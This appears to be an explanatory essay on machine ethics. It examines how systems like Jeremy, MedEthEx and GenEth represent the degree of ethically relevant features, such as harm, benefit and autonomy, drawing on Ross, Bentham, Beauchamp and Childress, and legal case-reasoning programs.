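# Representing how strongly a moral feature is present: degrees of ethically relevant features in machine ethics

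## Moral features, duties and the difference between degree and weight

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to try to make machines behave acceptably towards the people they deal with. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) collected 49 papers describing 48 systems. They distinguish machines simply built to be safe, such as an aircraft autopilot, from *explicit ethical agents*, which are programmed with moral premises and use them to reach a decision.

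One way to build an explicit ethical agent is to have it compare possible actions by their *ethically relevant features*. These are properties that count morally for or against an action, such as hurting someone or going against their wishes. The day on which an action takes place is normally not such a feature, unless somebody promised to do it on another day. Most of these features come in amounts. An action can hurt a little or a lot, and it can respect a person's wishes fully or only in part. The *degree* of a feature is how strongly it is present or absent in a particular action (some papers use "intensity" or "level"). A program that compares actions this way needs a format for degrees. It also needs people with ethical expertise to supply both the degrees and the judgements from which it derives its rule for comparing actions.

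### Duties that can give way

The systems that started this line of work took their account of morality from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) argued against two simpler theories. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises, have no exceptions, while G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross thought that neither theory fits what people believe on reflection. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the appointment if that would prevent a serious accident. The promise still matters, but a more pressing duty overrides it.

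Ross called obligations of this sort *prima facie duties*: they hold unless a stronger one overrides them in the case at hand. He apologised for the phrase, because it suggests a duty that only seems to exist, and he meant a real feature of the situation. His list has seven entries:

- fidelity, or keeping promises
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude for services received
- justice, which for Ross meant happiness in line with merit
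- beneficence, or making others' condition better
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others

Ross did not claim that his list of seven duties was complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) notes that he later folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence, leaving five basic duties. Writers on machine ethics usually cite the original seven.

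Medical ethics has a shorter list of four principles, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. Autonomy is the new item. According to the summary in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, this principle forbids controlling other people's autonomous actions and also calls for positive action, such as checking that a patient has understood what the doctor told them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* describes the four principles as binding only prima facie, with no ranking fixed in advance, and as closely related to Ross's approach.

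Ross's list doesn't rank the duties, so it doesn't settle what someone should do when two of them conflict. He held that no general rules exist for comparing them, and that a person has to study the situation as fully as possible and form an opinion, which may be wrong. To express this he borrowed a line from Aristotle, which the lecture slides *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* translate as "The decision rests with perception." John Rawls later complained that any theory stopping there is only half a theory.

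In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) objected that Ross's advice lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, since they can always declare the convenient duty to be the important one. They also called the theory inconsistent, because an action can be right according to one duty and wrong according to another. This second objection looks weak, because Ross distinguished between what tends to make an act right and what is right on the whole, and an act can have tendencies both ways. The charge that the theory is incomplete is harder to answer, and it is a practical problem for anyone writing a program. Since a program lacks the moral perception that a person can rely on, it cannot choose an action without a *decision procedure*, which is an explicit method for getting from the conflicting duties to one action.

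Philosophers still disagree about whether such a procedure exists. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) examines what would follow for the four principles if morality cannot be codified. Anderson and colleagues took the modest position that a system can learn a procedure only as far as ethicists agree about particular cases, so they looked for an area of ethics where ethicists do agree.

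### Degree and weight

A conflict of duties involves two different quantities, degree and weight, and the word "strong" can refer to either. Suppose one person says they will join friends at the theatre, another promises to visit a sick friend, and neither turns up. Both have broken a promise, but the second breach is graver. The two cases differ in degree because the same feature is present in both, but there is more of it in the second.

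"Harm counts more than benefit" is a different kind of claim. It concerns *weight*, which is how much the duty not to harm counts relative to the duty to help when the two conflict. Nobody could work out from it how much harm a particular action does. Ross made this claim. He regarded non-maleficence as the more binding duty because we would not think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another. Beauchamp and Childress agreed, calling duties not to injure "more stringent than our duties to benefit others" in a passage quoted in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*.

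Degree and weight can favor different actions. A nurse who firmly believes that harm counts more than benefit will still give a vaccination that hurts slightly and may prevent a serious disease, because the harm is so small and the benefit so large. *Compassionate Principlism* recounts an example from Beauchamp and Childress in which a physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She asks herself how urgently the boy needs to get there, whether the trip could wait, and whether a colleague could take the emergency. These questions, like much of what people call weighing, are about degrees in a particular case, not about whether promises in general outrank patients.

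Ross also gave an example in which keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while doing something else would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom no promise was made. If only the amount of good counted, one would have to break the promise. Ross thought that people do not believe this, and that only a much larger gap would justify breaking the promise. The units of good in this example are degrees, and the weight of fidelity determines how large that gap must be.

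Utilitarians reply that a broken promise also damages trust, so the totals of 1,000 and 1,001 were wrong. Ross responded by raising B's figure until it slightly more than made up for the lost trust, and he still found the promise binding. He had more trouble when his contemporary W. A. Pickard-Cambridge asked why some promises bind more than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross answered that what they promise is worth more, or that the other person's expectation is more vivid, but utilitarians already count both as goods. If the degree of a broken promise depends partly on how much good was at stake, then anyone who rates actions duty by duty may count some of the same good twice, once under fidelity and once under beneficence.

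Confusingly, the literature sometimes uses "degree" to mean weight. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher David Phillips, for whom a prima facie duty has "a certain degree of obligatoriness or weight". Some cases are also hard to classify. Ross held that an explicit promise binds more than a casual one, and one could describe this as a heavier duty or a graver breach. It seems better to treat it as a difference in degree, because it concerns the particular promise and not promises in general.

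### Where the measuring came from

The hope of doing ethics with numbers is older than any of this. Hutcheson, in *Ideas of virtue and moral good*, a work of 1725, already has a section on how to compute the morality of actions. The version that machine ethics took up is Jeremy Bentham's. Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, named seven circumstances that make a pleasure or pain greater or smaller, and in a footnote Bentham reports that people had since come to call them "dimensions of value":

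- intensity
- duration
- certainty
- propinquity, which is nearness in time
- fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- purity, the chance that the opposite kind will not follow
- extent, the number of people affected

To judge an act, Bentham would add up the pleasures it brings one person, subtract the pains, repeat this for everyone else, and combine the results. He saw this process as an ideal to keep in view and did not expect anyone to complete it before every moral judgement.

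Anderson and colleagues turned a simplified version of Bentham's calculus into a program, Jeremy. For each person affected, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, worth 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2, and one of three levels of likelihood, worth 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two values for each person and adds up the results. If one person will very likely find an outing somewhat pleasant and another has a small chance of finding it very unpleasant, the outing scores (1 × 0.8) + (−2 × 0.2) = 0.4. Jeremy keeps three of Bentham's seven dimensions: intensity, certainty and extent.

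The team then dropped the theory because adding up pleasure could justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists reject. They kept measuring, however, and in their later work the degree to which a duty is satisfied or violated combines intensity, duration and the number of people affected. Unlike Bentham, who had one thing to measure, a follower of Ross has several, and a unit of harm may not be the same size as a unit of disrespect.

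Ross believed that the good in an act has a definite amount but doubted that anyone could put an exact figure on it. This raises the question of what the figures in such a system mean. The standard vocabulary for that question comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) distinguished several kinds of scale. An *ordinal scale* only ranks, as the hardness scale for minerals does. On an *interval scale*, equal steps stand for equal differences, as with degrees Celsius, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. If a system scores a severe harm −2 and a lesser one −1, the numbers at least rank the two. A separate argument is needed to show that the step from no harm to the lesser harm equals the step from the lesser harm to the severe one.

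### The patient who refuses treatment

Anderson and colleagues chose medical ethics and built MedEthEx, an advisor for a single type of dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, and the patient, a competent adult, has refused it. The health worker can either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. These two actions, each with its ratings, make up a *case*.

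All four medical principles except justice bear on the choice. Autonomy is the difficult one. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear. A health worker who suspects that one of these conditions is not met has some reason to talk to the patient again.

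The team trained MedEthEx on four of 18 possible cases. The 18 cases combine three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit, and whether the refusal is fully autonomous (3 × 3 × 2). For the *verdicts*, the judgements of which action is right, they relied on the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on their own team's ethicist, whose views they took to reflect a general consensus.

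In case 1, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him, because of a long-standing religious belief. In case 2, a patient refuses medicine because of false rumours that it is unsafe. The medicine would only ease some symptoms of a virus that has to run its course. In case 3, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. In case 4, a man with a very large benign growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery. The growth has hurt his career and social life, and his doctor believes he is refusing because of depression.

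The ratings run from −2, a serious violation of the duty, to +2, its maximal satisfaction.

| Case | Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 | |
| | Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 | Right |
| 2 | Try again | 0 | +1 | −1 | |
| | Accept | 0 | −1 | +1 | Right |
| 3 | Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 | Right |
| | Accept | −1 | −1 | +1 | |
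| 4 | Try again | 0 | +2 | −1 | Right |
| | Accept | 0 | −2 | +1 | |

A companion conference paper on MedEthEx chooses and numbers its cases differently, so a case number there need not match the same number here.

In MedEthEx, the first column of ratings, nonmaleficence, also covers preventing harm, which the usual summary of Beauchamp and Childress puts under beneficence. In case 1, for example, trying again scores +2 on nonmaleficence because it would probably prevent a death. MedEthEx uses beneficence to mean improving the patient's quality of life.

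Case 1 also shows the difference between degree and weight. Trying again rates far higher than accepting on two of the three duties, and a man's life is at stake, yet the ethicists' verdict is to accept his decision. The six ratings don't explain this verdict, which rests on a conviction about weight: a competent adult's fully autonomous decision about his own body stands, even when the health worker thinks it a terrible mistake.

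## Why recording a feature as present or absent is not enough

The MedEthEx table rates each action from −2 to +2 on every duty. A simpler table would record only whether an action serves a duty, goes against it or does neither. Ethicists would disagree less about its entries, since people who agree that a treatment prevents harm may still disagree about how much.

Researchers still use this simple coding. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models pick up a user's values or only the user's taste in style. Each option in a choice had one value, drawn from six of Ross's duties and five values from psychology, and one surface feature, such as formal language. An imaginary user might always prefer non-maleficence in formal language to justice in informal language. When the researchers swapped the styles, nine models followed the value in only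 30% of choices on average. Bare labels are enough for this test because the researchers decided in advance what the user prefers. But a real person who usually puts avoiding harm first would probably make an exception when the harm was trivial and the injustice serious, and bare labels don't record how serious either one is.

### A test for contradictions

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, a paper on a program that derives ethical rules through a dialogue with ethicists, stated the principle that puts simple coding to the test. If two cases have the same features to the same degree, an action cannot be right in one while the comparable action is wrong in the other. Philosophers know a general form of this idea as supervenience: two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. A designer can run it as a test:

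1. Write down the features of each case, leaving out the verdict.
2. Group the cases whose descriptions are identical.
3. Look for a group in which the experts gave opposite verdicts.

If experts give different verdicts on cases with identical recorded features, then either one of the verdicts is a mistake or the coding has left out something that mattered to the experts. The cases may differ in a feature that nobody recorded, or they may share a feature that is stronger in one of them. More cases or a better learning algorithm won't help, because any rule that uses only the recorded features has to treat these cases alike and will therefore contradict at least one of the verdicts.

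Cases 2 and 4 in the MedEthEx table fail this test when their ratings are reduced to plus and minus signs. In case 2, a patient refuses medicine for a virus because of false rumours, and in case 4, a depressed man refuses surgery on his face.

| Case | Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Try again | 0 | + | − | |
| | Accept | 0 | − | + | Right |
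| 4 | Try again | 0 | + | − | Right |
| | Accept | 0 | − | + | |

In both cases, trying again serves benefit and accepting serves autonomy, yet the verdicts are opposite. In the full table, the cases differ only in the size of the benefit, rated 1 in case 2 and 2 in case 4. Anderson and colleagues also explained the verdicts by the size of the benefit, reasoning that the medicine would do too little good to justify another attempt, while the surgery could vastly improve the man's life.

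It is possible to work out how much damage the simple coding would do across all 18 possible cases. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, an article of 2009, report that the rule MedEthEx learned from its four cases gives the correct answer in the other 14. Under that rule, a doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and either some harm or a large benefit is at stake. Otherwise the doctor should accept. With signs alone, the 18 cases collapse into four descriptions:

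| Harm at stake | Benefit at stake | Cases | Accepting is right | Trying again is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The best a program can do is pick the more common verdict for each description, which gets 2 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 11 cases right. A program that always accepted the refusal would also get 11 right.

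### A missing feature or a missing degree

Most of this loss comes from autonomy. The 2009 article describes a milder version of case 1, the religious patient who refuses an antibiotic. In this version, the complications that the drug would prevent are unlikely to be severe. The ratings match those of case 3, the cancer patient who has convinced himself that he is healthy, except that accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy instead of +1. The doctor should accept the religious patient's refusal but try again to change the cancer patient's mind.

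Anderson and Anderson count this as a difference in degree, between a strong and a weak affirmation of autonomy. However, MedEthEx treats "Is this refusal fully autonomous?" as a yes-or-no question, so a designer could just as well add the answer as a new feature. Present-or-absent coding then gets 17 of the 18 cases right, and the only remaining contradiction is between cases 2 and 4.

A contradiction doesn't show whether the designer should add a feature or widen a range. Even in cases 2 and 4, where one patient believes false rumours and the other is depressed, a designer could add depression as a feature and leave the range for benefit unchanged. The ethicists' stated reasons make this a poor choice here, but designers won't always have such reasons to go by.

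Sometimes the two repairs lead to different verdicts in new cases, and then the designer can ask the experts about those. The GenEth paper includes two cases about a car that can take over from its driver. One driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should leave the driver in control. Another is greatly exceeding the speed limit with no apparent excuse, and the car should take over. Anderson and Anderson separate these cases in two ways: they rate the second driver's speeding as more serious, and they record imminent harm to the passenger in the hospital case. Either difference would be enough to remove the contradiction, but they have different consequences for two further drivers:

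| Speeding | Passenger needs hospital | Experts' verdict | If only the degree of speeding counts | If only the passenger's need counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Yes | Leave control | Leave control | Leave control |
| Great | No | Take over | Take over | Take over |
| Some | No | Not yet asked | Leave control | Take over |
| Great | Yes | Not yet asked | Take over | Leave control |

A designer who can invent differences of degree could explain away any inconsistency in the experts' verdicts. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (Prakken and van Woerkom, 2025), a paper on how past legal cases bind later ones, discusses an example that shows what limits this. Two parents want to treat their children consistently. Max folded his clothes but didn't pay attention in class, and he got ice cream. Emma made her bed but interrupted her teacher. If the parents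 record only whether each child behaved well or badly at home and at school, they owe Emma ice cream too. They can consistently refuse her if they hold that interrupting a teacher is worse than not paying attention.

That view also constrains what they can decide in other cases. The parents also think that making a bed does more to tidy a room than folding clothes. If Emma had made her bed and merely been inattentive, she would have done better than Max at home and no worse at school, so to be consistent with his case, they would have to give her the ice cream. A difference of degree invented to rescue one verdict is likely to require an unwanted verdict in another case.

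### Several yes-or-no features in place of a scale

Someone who prefers present-or-absent coding can accept all of this and simply split the feature, recording "some harm" and "severe harm" separately. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies tables of yes-or-no entries, does this routinely. Ignatov (2017), in *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, rewrites students' marks from 7 to 10 as a row of yes-or-no columns: at most 7, at most 8, and so on. For harm, it is more natural to count upwards:

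| Harm | At least some harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Some | Yes | No |
| Severe | Yes | Yes |

A scale with *k* levels above zero needs *k* yes-or-no columns if each column means "at least this much". Counting zero as a level, the scale has *k* pairs of adjacent levels, and each column can separate only one pair because it switches from no to yes only once along the scale. The full MedEthEx range from −2 to +2 therefore takes four columns, two for satisfying a duty and two for violating it. Encoding the levels as binary numbers would take fewer columns for a long scale, but a single column would no longer have a meaning such as "severe harm".

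The columns also need a rule that severe harm implies some harm. Without it, two columns allow four combinations, one of which (severe harm without some harm) makes no sense. With ten levels above zero, there are 1,024 combinations, and only 11 make sense.

Ganter, Hanika and Hirth (2023) show in *Scaling Dimension* that treating "very small", "small", "large" and "very large" as four separate labels loses their order, so a search for small things leaves out the very small ones. The same mistake could be dangerous in medicine, because a program that learns to try again when a patient faces "some harm" might not do so when a patient faces severe harm.

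Programs that model legal reasoning handle the order differently. CATO, a program that argues about American trade-secret cases, has one factor for secrets that the owner disclosed to outsiders and another for secrets in the public domain. As *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) explains, the stronger factor applies in place of the weaker one. This avoids the rule that severe implies slight, but the designer still has to specify which factor is stronger. Because both methods need the designer to order the levels, splitting a feature is just another way of writing its degrees.

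One advantage of the notation is that a designer can add columns only where they are needed to separate different verdicts. *SSIDS* (2020), a paper on detecting intrusions into computer networks, describes a procedure that puts the observations in order and adds a cut-off only where the classification changes. The same procedure works for the MedEthEx patients who have no harm at stake and whose refusals are not fully autonomous. In order of increasing benefit, the verdicts are accept, accept, and try again, so one cut-off between some benefit and a large benefit is enough.

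Three yes-or-no features reproduce all 18 verdicts: whether the refusal is fully autonomous, whether any harm is at stake, and whether the benefit is large. This is the best argument for present-or-absent coding. Cases 2 and 4 contradicted each other because the coding counted any benefit, however small, as present, and that threshold was too low. But a designer has to distinguish small benefits from large ones before finding the right threshold.

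### How many levels the verdicts require

Moving the line doesn't always work. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, sets out rules for trade-secret cases based on a standard legal text and on precedents. One question is whether the owner kept the information secret. If the owner has no special agreements restricting what outsiders may do with it, the rules give these answers:

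| Owner's security measures | No disclosure | Disclosed to outsiders | In the public domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adequate nor wholly lacking | Secret | Not secret | Not secret |
| Adequate | Secret | Secret | Not secret |

The answer changes between no disclosure and disclosure to outsiders in the first row, and between disclosure to outsiders and the public domain in the second. A coding with only two values for disclosure has to merge two of the three columns, and it will get an answer wrong whichever two it merges.

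This argument shows that some sets of verdicts require more than two values for a feature. It does not show that harm or benefit varies continuously, and no finite list of cases could, because such a list never requires more levels of a feature than there are cases. It also does not establish how many levels a feature should have in general. Disclosure needs three in this example, whereas harm in MedEthEx needs only two, although the team gave it three. Anderson and Anderson expected the number to depend on how many gradations are needed to distinguish cases, and GenEth widens its ranges as contradictions appear.

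Features that trade off against each other require more cut-offs. Bench-Capon's example is people who claim to have moved their tax residence abroad. Suppose a court accepts a claim based on 36 months abroad and 60% of income earned there, rejects one based on 48 months and 20%, and accepts one based on 60 months and 20%. No single cut-off for time abroad fits these decisions, because the time required depends on the income. Bench-Capon and Atkinson therefore argue in *Dimensions and Values for Reasoning with Legal Cases* that some decisions require the actual magnitudes. Bench-Capon still prefers to record the result as one yes-or-no feature, "income sufficient given absence", but filling it in requires both figures.

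### Duties that seem to be all-or-nothing

Many features need only two values. HYPO, the program from which CATO developed, compared cases along 13 dimensions. According to Bench-Capon, ten of them could take only two values. Bribery, for instance, either helped the plaintiff or did not apply. Citizenship is an even clearer example, since a person either is a British citizen or is not.

Absolutists in ethics think that some duties are all-or-nothing. For Kant, a lie is wrong whatever good it might do, and many people think that a right is either violated or not. An absolutist may also worry that if lies are graded by how serious they are, somebody will look for a benefit large enough to outweigh one, and an absolute duty rules out that kind of weighing.

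A violation can be more or less serious even if nothing can outweigh it. Anderson and Anderson (2009) count questioning a patient's decision as a weak violation of autonomy, and forcing the patient to act against his will as a strong one. Someone who thought no benefit could justify either could still see that force is worse. Similarly, in trade-secret law, information can be more or less valuable, but as Bench-Capon and Atkinson point out, no amount of value protects it against a competitor who discovers it by legitimate means.

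An absolutist can reply that these degrees make no difference to what anyone should do. If every lie is forbidden, a program only has to determine whether a statement is a lie. This is correct as long as the program has an honest option. A third value would never be needed to pass the contradiction test either, because experts who held this view would give the same verdict on a small lie as on a large one. Degrees are useful when every available action breaks the duty and the program must choose the least bad, although an absolutist may deny that such situations arise. They also help after a duty has been broken, in working out how large an apology or how much compensation someone owes.

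Even a strict yes-or-no duty depends on a decision about what counts as breaking it. Prakken and van Woerkom note that the strength of a bribery finding can depend on exactly what the defendant did, and that cut-off points are not always easy to identify. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* mentions a company that hires a competitor's former employee at well over the market rate to get information, which a court may treat as similar to bribery. Paying slightly over the market rate is ordinary recruitment, so someone has to decide how far above it is too far before recording the duty as broken or not.

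## Setting a scale and rating an action on it

Recording degrees requires deciding what each number stands for. Two people who both rate a harm −2 agree only if they mean the same thing by −2. Anderson and colleagues therefore gave MedEthEx *anchors*, plain descriptions that fix the meaning of each point on a scale. They wrote a separate set for each duty, in terms of the one dilemma the program handles, a patient's refusal of treatment.

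| Rating | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Likely to cause severe, preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved quality of life a lot | Not used |
| −1 | Likely to cause some preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| 0 | Unlikely to cause or prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not used |
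| +1 | Likely to prevent some harm | Likely to improve it somewhat | Follows the patient's wishes but doubts that the decision is fully autonomous |
| +2 | Likely to prevent severe harm | Likely to improve it a lot | Follows the patient's wishes and believes that the decision is fully autonomous |

The dilemma limits autonomy to three of the five values. Every case involves the patient's autonomy, so no action scores 0. Nobody proposes to force the treatment on the patient, so no action scores −2.

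Trying again scores −1 whether or not the refusal is fully autonomous. Pressing a patient who has thought the matter through scores no lower than pressing one who is confused, because −2 is for force. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't.

### What zero means

The two zeros in the table have different meanings. The 0 for nonmaleficence means that one action is unlikely to cause or prevent harm, while the 0 for beneficence means that neither action is likely to help. In another version of the GenEth paper, Anderson and Anderson use 0 for a duty that is "not involved".

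None of these meanings fits an action that both prevents and causes harm. Suppose an operation would end one severe pain but probably cause another just as bad. The anchors for −2 and +2 both apply. A rater might compromise on 0, but then the operation gets the same rating as one that has nothing to do with harm. This loses an important distinction if the experts think a surgeon needs a stronger justification for causing harm than for leaving things as they are. Rating harm caused and harm prevented as two separate features would avoid the problem.

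A beneficence rating of −2 means that the other action would have made the patient's life much better, not that the rated action makes it worse. Accepting the refusal of surgery by the man with the growth on his face scores −2 because surgery was available. If no surgery existed, leaving him in the same condition would score 0. Because these ratings depend on both actions, a designer can't copy them into a case with a different alternative. They also stop making sense when there are three or more actions, because "the other action" could be any of several.

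### Whether violation and satisfaction share a scale

All the Andersons' systems put violating a duty and satisfying it at opposite ends of one scale. This is convenient because subtracting one action's rating from another's gives a single number for each duty. It also assumes that causing harm and preventing it are opposites on a single dimension.

In case 1, the doctor who accepts the religious patient's refusal scores −2 on nonmaleficence, the rating for an action likely to cause severe, preventable harm, although the infection would kill the patient, not the doctor's action. A doctor who gave the same patient a lethal injection would also score −2. Ross and many others think that killing is worse than failing to save, but this scale can't represent the difference. This doesn't matter in MedEthEx, because neither of its two actions injures the patient directly, but a designer who reused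 the scale for a robot that can knock people over would need a separate feature for harm the robot itself does.

Because features and duties share a scale, it is also easy to get the sign wrong. In GenEth, Anderson and Anderson give a *feature* a positive number when it is present in an action and a negative number when it is absent. They give a *duty* a positive number when the action satisfies it. The two numbers are the same for respect for autonomy but opposite for harm, because the duty is to minimise harm. An action with harm at +1 therefore scores −1 on the duty, and someone who enters a severe harm as +2 in the duty field records that the action prevents severe harm.

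GenEth uses the verdict to guess whether a duty is to maximise or minimise a feature. If the feature is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, the program proposes a duty to maximise it, and in the reverse case a duty to minimise it. This guess can be wrong when another consideration decided the case. The other version of the paper gives the example of a system that reminds patients to take their medicine and can notify someone when they refuse. A patient doesn't want to take a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify anyone. Since the benefit was absent from the right action, the program proposed a duty to *minimise* benefit, which the ethicist had to reject.

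### How many levels

MedEthEx had five levels from the start. Its training program offered the ethicist the labels "very satisfied", "somewhat satisfied", "not involved", "somewhat violated" and "very violated", and converted them to numbers from +2 to −2. GenEth begins with a range of −1 to +1 for each feature and adds levels when two cases with identical ratings have opposite verdicts.

The medication example shows how this works:

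1. In the first case, the patient will be harmed by missing a dose. The right action is to notify, and the ethicist records harm. The program gives notifying +1 and not notifying −1 on the duty to minimise harm.
2. In the second case, the medicine offers only a small benefit, and the right action is not to notify. Benefit counts in favour of notifying, so the program asks for something that counts the other way. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy and also enters it for the first case.
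3. In the third case, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the right action is to notify. The ratings for benefit and autonomy are the same as in the second case, so the program reports a contradiction.
4. The ethicist widens the range for benefit. Notifying now scores +2 on benefit in the third case and not notifying scores −2, while the second case keeps its ratings of +1 and −1.

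This procedure adds a distinction only when a verdict requires one, which is appealing, but each addition changes the meaning of the old numbers. As long as 1 is the highest value for benefit, it covers every benefit, however large. Once 2 exists, 1 means a small benefit, and someone should review all the earlier cases. The harm in the first case is rated 1 only because the range ended there. If a later case introduces harm at 2, the ethicist must decide whether missing that first dose was also a severe harm.

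A long scale fixed in advance avoids this re-rating, but people must then make distinctions that may never affect a verdict. Each additional level is also another place where two raters can disagree, and measures of inter-rater agreement show these disagreements.

### How the wording of an anchor can change a verdict

Anchors reduce disagreement only if people can tell which one applies. In MedEthEx, relieving a symptom seems to fit both +1 on nonmaleficence, because it prevents some harm, and +1 on beneficence, because it somewhat improves the patient's quality of life.

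Case 2, in which a patient refuses medicine for a virus, depends on this choice. The team counted the relief as a benefit only and gave both actions 0 on nonmaleficence. A rater who regards fever and aching as "some harm" would give trying again +1 and accepting −1. Compare the result with case 3, the cancer patient who has convinced himself that he is healthy:

| Case | Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy | Verdict |
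|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, with symptoms counted as harm | Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 | |
| | Accept | −1 | −1 | +1 | Right |
| 3 | Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 | Right |
| | Accept | −1 | −1 | +1 | |

The two cases now have identical ratings but opposite verdicts, so no rule based on the ratings could produce both. Under MedEthEx's own rule, the doctor in case 2 should try again. The program's success with these cases therefore depends on a boundary between harm and lack of benefit that the anchors don't specify. An anchor such as "likely to cause lasting injury, serious pain or earlier death" would specify it, but would require deciding in advance which discomforts don't count as harm.

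Case 3 raises the opposite worry, that one fact is counted twice. Anderson and colleagues explain the harm rating by saying that the patient would die sooner, and the benefit rating by saying that he would lose the chance of a somewhat longer life. These look like two descriptions of the same few months. A program that added the two ratings would count those months twice, but MedEthEx's verdict is unaffected because its rule checks whether any harm is at stake and doesn't add the ratings.

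"Severe" is also ambiguous. The infection and the cancer both end in death, but the team rated the first harm as "severe" and the second as "some", presumably because they considered how much life a death takes away, and the cancer patient stands to lose only a few months. Someone who took "severe" to cover any death would rate case 3 differently. Fuzzy logic makes the border between two levels less sharp by letting a value fit a label such as "severe" to some extent, but the designer still has to explain what the label measures.

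### What goes into the number

The anchors for nonmaleficence all refer to likelihood, so they score small risks badly if raters apply them literally. An action with a 10% chance of killing the patient is not *likely* to cause harm, so it scores 0, while an action that will probably cause a mild rash scores −1. A sensible rater would ignore the wording and give the first action a worse score, but then the anchors would no longer determine the score.

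Jeremy, the team's earlier program based on Bentham's calculus, keeps likelihood separate until the last step. Suppose someone wants to treat a friend. They can take her to lunch, which she will very likely find somewhat pleasurable, or queue for a concert that she would love but that has probably sold out.

| Option | Pleasure | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Concert | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

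Lunch ranks higher because its small but likely good scores twice as much as the concert's large but unlikely one. If the chance of getting tickets rises from "not very likely" to "somewhat likely", the concert scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and ranks higher instead.

The result also depends on the assumption that "very pleasurable" is worth twice as much as "somewhat pleasurable". At the lowest likelihood, the concert would score higher than lunch only if "very pleasurable" were worth more than 4, and the labels are compatible with such a value. Jeremy's lowest available likelihood is 0.2, so it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance like a one-in-five chance.

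For one person, a reader can work out the pleasure and likelihood from Jeremy's score, because each combination gives a different product. This is no longer possible once the program adds several people's scores together. A total of 0.8 might mean that one person will very likely be somewhat pleased, or that two people each have a small chance of being very pleased.

MedEthEx goes further and uses a single level to cover intensity, duration and the number of people affected. Its dilemma concerns a single patient, so the number of people never varies, and the cases don't test whether raters can combine all three consistently. Outside the clinic, raters would have to decide whether a month of moderate pain for one person is as bad as a day of it for thirty. The anchors don't cover such comparisons, so two raters who agree about every fact could still give different numbers.

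GenEth takes a third approach, in which time and probability are what Anderson and Anderson call "meta-features": they affect the values of features but are not features themselves. Another component of the system must determine how much harm an action involves at a given moment and how probable that value is. The ethical principle then compares the values it receives. This keeps the meaning of a rating simple, and the principle can stay the same when the forecasts change. But the other component still has to supply one whole number for a 10% chance of severe harm, and choosing 0, 1 or 2 is partly an ethical decision. That decision is now made outside the principle that the ethicists approved.

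### Jones's moral intensity

Research on business ethics offers a longer list of what can make a moral matter more or less serious. Jones (1991), in *Ethical Decision Making by Individuals in Organizations*, called it *moral intensity*. *An Analysis of the Factor Structure of Jones’ Moral Intensity Construct* (2006) quotes the definition: "the extent of issue-related moral imperative in a situation". It has six components, most of which have some counterpart in the Andersons' programs:

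| Component | What it measures | Treatment in the Andersons' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | The total harm or benefit | Part of the degree |
| Social consensus | How far people agree that the act is good or bad | Not in the degree, but the programs learn only from cases on which ethicists agree |
| Probability of effect | How likely the consequences are | A multiplier in Jeremy, part of the anchors in MedEthEx, a meta-feature in GenEth |
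| Temporal immediacy | How soon the consequences follow | A meta-feature in GenEth |
| Proximity | How close the decision maker feels to those affected | Left out |
| Concentration of effect | Whether the consequences fall on a few people or many | Left out |

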